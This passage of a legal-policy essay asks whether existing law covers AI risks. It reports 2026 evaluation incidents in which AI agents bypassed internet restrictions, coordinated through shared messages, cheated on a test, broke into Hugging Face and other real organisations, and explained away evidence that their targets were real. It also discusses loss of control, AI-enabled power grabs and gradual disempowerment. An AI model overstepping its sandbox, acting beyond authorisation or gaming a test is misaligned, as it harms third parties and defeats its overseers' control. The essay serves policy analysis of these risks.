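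Most of these texts also predate the busiest period of lawmaking. The hearings ended in 2024, most of the state reports are from 2023 and 2024, and the federal documents stop in January 2026. Nobody has yet applied the 24 risks to the laws that states passed later that year. A more basic gap is that all of these researchers looked only for texts about AI, so their counts leave out general legal rules that could also apply. For example, if an escaped model shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, under rules that judges developed long before computers existed.

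## What the existing categories leave out

A hospital suing over an escaped model would bring a fairly ordinary case. It knows that its computers stopped working, it can probably find out whose model was responsible, and a court can order the developer to pay. Other AI risks are harder to handle under existing law because they don't fit assumptions that most harm categories share.

### Five assumptions

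Most categories rest on the assumption that an identifiable victim knows about the injury and can complain, and that a court can establish a responsible person's fault. They also rest on the assumption that harm follows release, so a company's duties can begin when it offers a product to customers, and that money can repair the damage or at least compensate for it. Finally, they depend on a known use, such as hiring, from which legislators can tell who might get hurt and how.

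Few categories depend on all five assumptions. Copyright can apply to a model that nobody has released, product liability doesn't require carelessness, and Europe's safety rules apply before anyone is harmed. But a risk that violates two or three of the assumptions is hard to fit into any category.

| Risk | Assumptions it tends to break | Assumptions that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Known use; harm after release; fault, if the developer was careful | Identifiable victim |
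| Internal deployment | Harm after release; known use, since outsiders can't see it | Fault |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Identifiable victim; harm after release | Known use, at least to the developer |
| Interactions among many AI systems | Fault | Identifiable victim; money as a remedy |
| Concentration of power | Identifiable victim; money as a remedy; often fault | Known use |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Identifiable victim; fault; money as a remedy | Harm after release; known use |

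### Models under test that broke into real systems

The best evidence on the first two risks comes from accidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide what safeguards they need. In July it was running such a test on several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long series of actions without a person directing each step. Each was supposed to stay in a sealed computer environment and break into practice software to find a hidden answer.

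Instead, the agents bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, left one another messages in a shared software store, and looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use did most of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might produce the solution. METR, an independent research institute, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

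Much of this effort was useless even for passing the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They carried on because a paper about the test said that a right answer wasn't enough, although OpenAI's own version of the test would have accepted it.

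OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. A third stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

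Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It partly changed its mind after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident. It then concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran the software-package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

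Existing law could deal with parts of these cases. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and the damage seems small enough for OpenAI to pay. Negligence might not be hard to argue either. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27 and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant those signs were. After so many disclosures, the next developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape.

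Criminal law fits less well, because the main American hacking statute applies only when someone breaks into a computer knowingly or intentionally, and apparently no person at either company meant to. The organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusions couldn't have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. Most of the AI laws that legislators have built on older categories would not apply, because the research model had no customers.

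### The European Commission and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act was the most relevant AI law in force. A month before OpenAI's disclosure, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said that the act already covered agents and needed no update, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2.

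Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

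But the act might not apply at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping. On this reading, legislators meant to exempt tests like OpenAI's, and the research model would have stayed exempt because OpenAI never planned to release it.

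The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not mean it to leave the laboratory. The clause was written for companies that deliberately try out a product on the public, and a judge would have to stretch its meaning to cover an accident.

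The Commission has offered two replies. It told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. That works fairly well for a model the company later sells, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, because the tests were a stage in making a product, but less well for a prototype that nobody will sell. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market. Officials intend to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, objected that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. He thinks the act needs updating if the exemption is that broad.

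Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, rejects the broad reading. He told MLex that the act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment. This is persuasive as a view of what legislators would have wanted, but the wording of the act supports it less. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out four ways to read the act as covering internal use, along with possible objections, and found the research exception particularly complex.

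The exemption also depends more on whether a model is published than on how dangerous it is. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may come under the act when they post a model online alongside a paper. A doctoral student who shares a modest model could therefore have legal duties that a company privately testing a model highly skilled at hacking does not.

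Even if the act applies, its remedies are designed for products on the market. The AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and the company had deactivated it by late July, according to OpenAI (2026). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can always say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests requiring preventive measures, which could include limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

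Reporting rules have similar gaps. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies may not have to report future incidents. In the United States, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the case as evidence that information-sharing requirements are too weak. Two members of Congress cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

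### Loss of control

The OpenAI agents met only part of the definition of loss of control. They acted outside the company's direction, but staff could stop them once it became clear what was happening, which took until July 19. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of more serious loss of control.

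There are good reasons for doubt. The companies had told these models to hack and had removed some of the usual safeguards, so the models took an assigned task much too far. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. Its newer models also behaved better. In a simulation of the software-package incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two later models. More generally, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of advanced AI by fairly ordinary means.

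But a model doesn't need a goal of its own to do serious damage, and 30 percent is still a lot. The doubts matter more for the choice of law. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and where that is true, a victim can argue negligence. But negligence law offers no remedy if a developer takes every precaution that experts recommend and the model escapes anyway. A law based on use doesn't help either, because nobody chose to use the model to break into Hugging Face.

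### Internal deployment and AI that speeds up AI research

Companies use their models internally for much more than testing. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of an internal model. The model might write code, run experiments and help train its successor, which could then do the same work faster. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that AI companies already describe their systems as heavily involved in research. Bengio and colleagues add that developers now automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, which may make it hard for people to verify that the safeguards work.

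Faster development is hard to classify as a legal harm. A company that improves its product faster has injured nobody and may have broken no promise, but it leaves everyone else less time to respond. The EU recently postponed its rules for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses by 16 months. A developer that trains a new generation of models every year would produce one during such a delay. If AI cut the interval to four months, the developer would produce four, and regulators would be writing rules for obsolete models. A hidden flaw might also pass from one generation to the next before anyone found it.

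How far the process can go is disputed. Faster researchers still need computing power, and some experiments can't be sped up, so writing code faster may leave the whole project waiting for something else. Those limits could keep the feedback modest, but oversight would still be a problem, because a company can lose track of how its models work long before progress becomes explosive.

Some people would still leave internal use unregulated, because fewer people have access to an internal model than to a public one, and the hacking tests exist to make released models safer. Heavy legal duties might also lead companies to test less. This is a good argument against requiring permission for every experiment, but a weaker one against requiring companies to contain tests properly, since the companies in these cases have all had reason to want better containment themselves.

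### Interactions among many AI systems

Harm can also come from systems that would each behave acceptably alone. Suppose 200 hospitals use AI agents to buy medicines, and each agent orders an extra week's supply when it detects that stocks are falling. The distributor has enough spare stock for 50 hospitals. All 200 agents order on the same morning, 150 hospitals get nothing extra, and some run out of an antibiotic. No hospital was careless. A court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and here it would have, because 149 hospitals would still have gone short if one had not ordered.

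That example is invented, but automated systems have triggered one another before. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped drive prices down sharply within minutes, and most of the losses reversed the same afternoon. The OpenAI incident involved newer systems, agents that divided up the work, shared what they found and sometimes adopted one another's goals. One agent paused to consider whether an attack was acceptable, and then another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

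OpenAI also found that the agents often got in one another's way, so they did not act like a single well-organised mind. More importantly for the law, every agent belonged to the same company, which left one obvious defendant. If the agents had belonged to 200 different owners, there would be no single obvious defendant. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes one failure. A hospital that followed such guidance might have nothing to report, because its own agent had worked as designed.

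### Concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and may fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing their work and obeying whoever controls it. A few executives or officials with sole access to the best models might then be able to seize power.

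Existing law covers parts of this problem. Competition law can stop a company from abusing a dominant position in a market, but a company that becomes dominant by building better models may have done nothing illegal, and competition law doesn't cover political power. A coup is a crime everywhere, but the law helps only if the courts survive, and money would not remedy the harm.

This argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, with no case like the Hugging Face break-in to examine. There is also some evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are three to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. With a gap that small, no group has sole access to a given level of capability for long. But the gap may not stay small, particularly if the leading developers use their best models to speed up their own research.

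People can lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight in wars. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Each step may be sensible. For example, a city that lets software assess planning applications gets quicker decisions, which may please residents, but after 20 years there may be nobody at city hall who understands the decisions well enough to overrule them.

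This risk fits existing law worst because everyone loses a little, nobody is at fault, and most of the people involved agreed to what happened. The illustrator who lost her commissions to a lawfully trained image generator is perhaps a small example. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because their governments hardly need to tax citizens and so may listen to them less, though political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Sceptics can also reply that people would still have their votes and could use them to slow things down, as they have with earlier technologies. They are right that the outcome isn't inevitable, but to prevent it a legislature would have to act on its own judgement about where things were heading, without waiting for a victim.

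### AI welfare

The AI system itself is another possible victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two Claude models included an assessment of the models' welfare. Many scientists doubt that such models have any welfare to assess. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A model trained on human writing would also produce sentences about suffering whether or not it suffered. If some future system could suffer, it would have no legal standing, and its owner would be the party most likely to have harmed it. Animals can't sue either, but prosecutors can enforce cruelty laws on their behalf, whereas no such law covers software.

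### When the harm is larger than the company

Loss of control and some other risks could also cause more harm than the responsible company can pay for, even when the victim, the culprit and the fault are all clear. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets, and its work has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a court can't collect more than the company has, so the company can expect to pay at most 0.1 percent of $20 billion, or $20 million a year, which is 2 percent of the expected harm.

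The gap weakens the company's incentive to prevent harm. For example, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million a year, but would reduce the company's expected payments by only $10 million a year. A company that cared only about its finances would not buy it, even under a perfectly enforced rule that made it liable for all the harm.

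The law professor Gabriel Weil takes up this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes making developers carry liability insurance, so that the money available to pay damages isn't limited to their own assets. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that condition here, because he wants to charge the company for a risk that no court could charge it for later.

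Suppose the same company also has a 10 percent chance each year of a smaller accident that results from the same weakness and does $10 million of damage. To cover the missing $980 million a year, a court would have to award $9.8 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The table shows how this would change the company's expected payments for the catastrophic risk. It leaves out compensation for the smaller accident and assumes that making one payment wouldn't affect the company's ability to make another.

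| Invented case | Expected payment per year | Share of the $1 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in assets, ordinary liability | $20 million | 2% |
| $500 billion in assets, ordinary liability | $500 million | 50% |
| $20 billion in assets and $100 billion of insurance | $120 million | 12% |
| $20 billion in assets, punitive damages of $9.8 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $20 billion in assets, punitive damages of $90 million | $29 million | 2.9% |

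The last row reflects a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. An award of $9.8 billion would be 980 times the compensation. Weil's plan might therefore need the courts to accept that these damages serve a different purpose, and they may reject that argument.

The sums also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were 0.01 percent, the right award would be $980 million, and a jury has no good way to choose between the two figures. A company might also respond by preventing the lesser accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for example by blocking the most common kind of break-in. Weil's supporters can fairly answer that a regulator would face the same uncertainty, and that charging nothing treats the risk as zero, which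 is almost certainly a worse estimate.

A more practical worry is that large damages could encourage secrecy. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company that faced a bill for billions might decide not to search. Weil's approach would therefore probably need to require companies to look for such accidents and report them, and to set the penalty for hiding an accident higher than the damages they would owe if they admitted it.

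Insurance avoids some of these difficulties, because an insurer can inspect a company's tests and charge more for poor containment. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. They may exclude the risk or charge so much that only the largest developers can afford cover, which would leave the best models in fewer hands. Even with an enormous policy of $100 billion, the company in the example would face only 12 percent of the expected harm.

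## Whether existing law is enough

These gaps don't prove that legislators must write new law. Judges can stretch old rules, and regulators may find that they already have the power they need, as the FCC did with cloned voices. People who argue about this are often answering different questions. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) give the example of a conversation about Uber in which one person asks whether the drivers are employees under current law and the other asks whether treating them as employees would be fair.

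Crootof and Ard separate three kinds of doubt about existing law. The first is whether a rule applies, for example whether a speed limit written for human drivers covers a self-driving car. The second is whether the rule, if it applies, still serves its purpose. A speed limit meant to allow for slow human reactions could be pointless for a computer, while one meant to save fuel makes as much sense as before. The third is which institution should decide, since none is ideal. Courts can extend the limit but have no general power to make law, legislatures lack expertise, and a road-safety agency may know little about robots. With AI, it also matters whether the responsible institution can detect violations and enforce the rule.

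Crootof and Ard think most existing law covers most new technologies most of the time, so they are not very worried about whether a rule applies. The two later questions are harder.

### The law of the horse

The best-known argument for relying on general law comes from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who told a 1996 conference on internet law that the subject was hardly a field of its own. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) points out that many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. But a student who read only the cases about kicks would learn little about the law of injuries, and even a future horse trader would do better to study the general rules.

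Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers knew enough to write rules for computers, warning that "the blind are not good trailblazers." American courts had not yet settled when a researcher could legally photocopy a journal article, and computers were changing much faster than photocopiers.

Easterbrook did want some new law. He favoured clearer copyright rules, property rights in internet addresses and software that would negotiate copying fees automatically. These help people bargain, so that if legislators give a right to the wrong party, the parties can trade it. This approach suits a dispute between a newspaper and an AI developer over training data. It is much less useful for loss of control over AI, because the people at risk can't all bargain with the developer. Easterbrook also wanted initial rules to be easy to reverse, since legislators often make mistakes, but a catastrophe that follows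 from a lax rule may be impossible to reverse.

*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) replied with the example of pornography. In a shop, the law, social disapproval and the price all help to keep children from buying it, and the shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell whether a visitor was a child, so the same legal rule achieved less online. The paper argues that law can also work indirectly, by changing other constraints on people, including software design. California's Adam's Law does this by relying on an age signal from a child's device or app store.

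The same reasoning applies to AI tests. A general ban on hacking threatens people with punishment, while a rule that developers must run hacking tests without an internet connection limits what a model can do. Lessig's reply shows that a general rule can depend on facts that technology changes, but it doesn't answer Easterbrook's other worry, that legislators won't understand the new facts well enough.

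### Elevators and libel

Thirty years after Easterbrook, Dickinson makes a similar case about AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that soon go out of date. When passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, courts dealt with accidents mostly under ordinary negligence rules, but legislatures still passed detailed statutes. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks the Minnesota law must have pleased the operators' union, and he expects large technology companies to shape AI statutes in the same way.

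Existing defamation law covers his best example, libel by chatbot, though it at first seems to need a new rule. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its AI had falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Defamation law has never required a person to write the offending words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied it to a phone book that had misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI company can be liable if it designed the model carelessly, or if it learns of a false statement and keeps publishing it. The law still protects reputations in these cases, and the victim can enforce it. American regulators took a similar approach to genetic engineering in the 1980s, choosing to rely mainly on existing statutes.

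The history of elevators is less favourable to general law than Dickinson suggests. In an 1895 case he cites, a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. That requirement was a general common-law rule, which New York's highest court abandoned only in 1916, in a case about a car wheel. Some of the elevator statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. Judges did adapt, but they had decades of accidents to learn from. They would have no such series of cases before a first AI catastrophe.

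Dickinson's point about lobbying can also support the opposite conclusion. Crootof and Ard note that if the law starts out permissive, the people a technology harms have to organise to change it, while if it starts out strict, those who profit from the technology have to. A few rich AI companies can organise more easily than thousands of rejected job applicants, so they are more likely to get an over-strict rule corrected than the applicants are to get a lax one fixed. Colorado's legislators, for example, cut back their AI act before it took effect.

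### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar policies, but they start from the technology. They think AI is transformative in the way electricity was, with effects that spread as fast as people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer has records of past accidents and a poker player has exact rules, but forecasters of AI disaster have neither. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs better reasons than controversial guesses to restrict people's freedom.

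They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. For example, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment to defend against bioterrorism. This works whether the terrorist learned from a chatbot or a website. They also warn that regulation can set categories too early. A law that treats all hiring software as high-risk may burden a program that only reads scanned application forms, although the EU's AI Act exempts some narrow tasks of this kind.

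This is not an argument that existing law is enough. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the argument is aimed at aggressive safety legislation, such as the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not at laws on deepfakes or other present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, much of which would take new statutes. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and co-authors, 2025) also found considerable agreement on near-term policy with forecasters who expect much faster change.

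In 2026 they stated more clearly what could prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards that point. They criticise people who treat existing professions and forms of governance as fixed, and say that institutions need "serious reforms". They still expect bottlenecks, and in their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

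The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Most businesses may adopt AI slowly, but OpenAI's agents, for example, caused harm by breaking into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had offered its research model to anyone. Better defences at Hugging Face, which a resilience policy recommends, would have helped, but rules about use would not have. Outsiders can't prepare for a capability that a developer keeps secret, so resilience depends on some of the disclosure duties that advocates of frontier laws want. The two sides disagree much more about whether a government should restrict development than about disclosure.

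### Present harms

Other critics argue that warnings of unprecedented danger from powerful AI draw attention away from the companies that build it. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied that AI was already doing harm because of choices particular companies had made. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

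Later that year the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and two other organisations proposed that governments enforce existing law vigorously and at once, add simple prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. So they want new law too, but aimed at what companies already do.

*Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection, because the executives present themselves as witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction. Leach's account of senators repeating industry beliefs at hearings gives this critique some support.

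But a convenient warning can still be true. Barrett mentions the July hacking and an Anthropic report on criminals and state-backed groups using the company's models to design bombs and pathogens, neither of which is science fiction. The industry also did not simply welcome laws on catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that self-interested companies were among those who opposed the bill Newsom vetoed.

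Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three online survey experiments published in 2025, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried participants more in any case.

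This is good evidence that the public can hold more than one AI worry at a time, at least just after reading a headline. It is weak evidence about legislators, because a survey participant can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, while a committee with ten free hearing days can't spend eight on each of two issues. Testing for distraction in a legislature would mean checking whether time spent on catastrophe displaced bills on present harms. The state laws of early 2026 show no obvious sign of this, since far more of them dealt with companion chatbots than with frontier models. But states might have enacted even more on present harms without the warnings about catastrophe.

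### The case for new law

Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that robots would require systematic changes in law because they can do physical harm, they behave in useful ways that their makers did not foresee, and people respond to them as if they were social beings. Calo had also proposed a federal robotics commission, at first mainly to give other institutions expert advice. Physical harm matters less for a chatbot than for a robot, but the other two qualities describe AI in 2026 well. Unforeseen behaviour makes it hard to prove in court that a harm was foreseeable, and people's attachment to companion chatbots is why states have regulated them.

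Crootof and Ard reject Calo's view that only exceptional technologies deserve this kind of study. A lawyer can notice that negligence law works badly for unforeseen behaviour without deciding whether AI is exceptional, and that seems the more useful approach. Calo's commission could still be useful, because courts and legislatures may lack expertise even about an ordinary technology.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and doubts that any law can control autonomous AI. When a company copies books from the internet, a court can rule the copying legal or illegal. But when an AI agent later acts on its own reasoning, Veitch argues, there is no legal person to judge and no sanction that could influence it. He compares applying law to such a system with reading a criminal statute to a horse. He uses "a-legality" for conduct that the law can't classify as legal or illegal.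 He doesn't propose a new statute, and he points out that even the EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses.

The comparison with a horse suggests a reply. When a horse kicks someone, a court today asks what the owner should have done rather than punishing the horse. A company that runs an AI agent can likewise pay damages, and a legislature can require it to contain the agent. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money, because a court may struggle to find an owner. That is a reason to place duties on people before they release such an agent, although Veitch would probably expect those duties to fail too.

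Advocates of frontier regulation are more hopeful about law but want to use it earlier. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean controlling when developers in a given place may build AI above a stated level of capability. No general legal rule does this. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, a court in a negligence case has no standard of care to apply, and compensation would not help if the harm were human extinction.

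Supporters disagree about how far to go. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try pacing but objects that nobody has worked out what it means or how to enforce it. This is a serious problem for a statute, because companies have to know which models need permission. A technical definition can also become outdated quickly. Crootof and Ard describe a 1992 American law on home music recording. Its drafters did not expect people to play music on computers and excluded hard drives, so the law missed MP3 players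 and was useless within six years. Many opponents of pacing also fear losing ground to China. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American industry would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

### President Trump's claim

On September 14, 2026, President Trump argued that existing law is enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves.

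Government has a lot of power over AI companies, but how much that power helps depends on the harm, as four cases from earlier sections suggest. The assessments of these cases are rough and mostly concern American law.

| Case | Does a rule apply? | Does it serve its purpose? | Can someone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot libels an activist | Yes, defamation | Largely | Yes, the activist can sue |
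| Ranking software marks down women | Yes, discrimination law | Only if someone finds the pattern | With difficulty, because applicants can't see one another's results |
| A scammer clones a voice | Yes, fraud | Partly, since it seldom reaches the company that made the tool | Rarely, if the caller is abroad |
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company | Negligence probably; criminal hacking law probably not | Partly, since damages come after the harm | Only if the victim or the developer notices and speaks up |

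Trump's claim is mostly about the first question, and he is largely right about that, because a rule of some kind applies in every row. He is less convincing on the other two. Being able to charge a company with hacking doesn't help a prosecutor much when nobody intended the break-in. His administration was also trying to displace some state AI laws, which would leave fewer officials able to act.

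He also treats the president's power to act as if it placed a duty on the companies. A president can summon executives to the White House, as Johnson said he and Trump were doing that week, and may persuade them to be careful. But a president can also choose not to, and the next one may have other priorities. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that he thought the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced models, and that he wanted a law so the testing would continue.

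## How earlier risks came to have their own law

The statute Senator Hawley wants would have many precedents. Privacy, unsafe medicines, pollution, nuclear energy and financial crises were all first governed by laws made for something else, or by hardly any law, and later got rules of their own. Genetic engineering got its own rules in Europe but not in the United States. These six histories help in judging how likely AI is to get its own rules, and how soon.

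### Policy windows and focusing events

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that advocates have already worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A new law becomes likely when someone joins all three during a short "window of opportunity". A window may open when a statistic such as the crime rate gets worse, or after what Kingdon called a focusing event, such as a disaster.

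Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997, in a definition that *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or reveal possible future harm. The harm must be concentrated on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

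*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) partly retracts an earlier theory that focusing events such as disasters teach people what the real problem is. Rival groups can interpret the same disaster differently. An event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a new policy by itself.

Kingdon's account explains change better than it explains decades without change. To explain the decades without change, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a policy monopoly, in which the same institutions control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it.

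### Privacy, from an article to four torts

In 1890 an American had little protection against a newspaper that printed embarrassing but accurate facts about her. Defamation law covered only false statements, and property and contract law helped only if someone had taken something or broken a promise. In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that social and economic changes "entail the recognition of new rights". Both were Boston lawyers who disliked the gossip press and the new portable cameras. They pointed to old cases in which courts had stopped the publication of private letters, and argued that these rulings had protected the writer's "inviolate personality", although the judges had spoken of property.

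Courts were slow to recognize a right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The decision caused an outcry, and within a year the state legislature had banned the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without consent. Georgia's highest court accepted a broader right to privacy in 1905.

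By 1960 the law professor William Prosser could sort several hundred cases into four torts, or civil wrongs: prying into someone's private affairs, publicising private facts, presenting someone in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for gain. None of this led to an agency. Judges developed the law one lawsuit at a time, which helps explain why it took 70 years.

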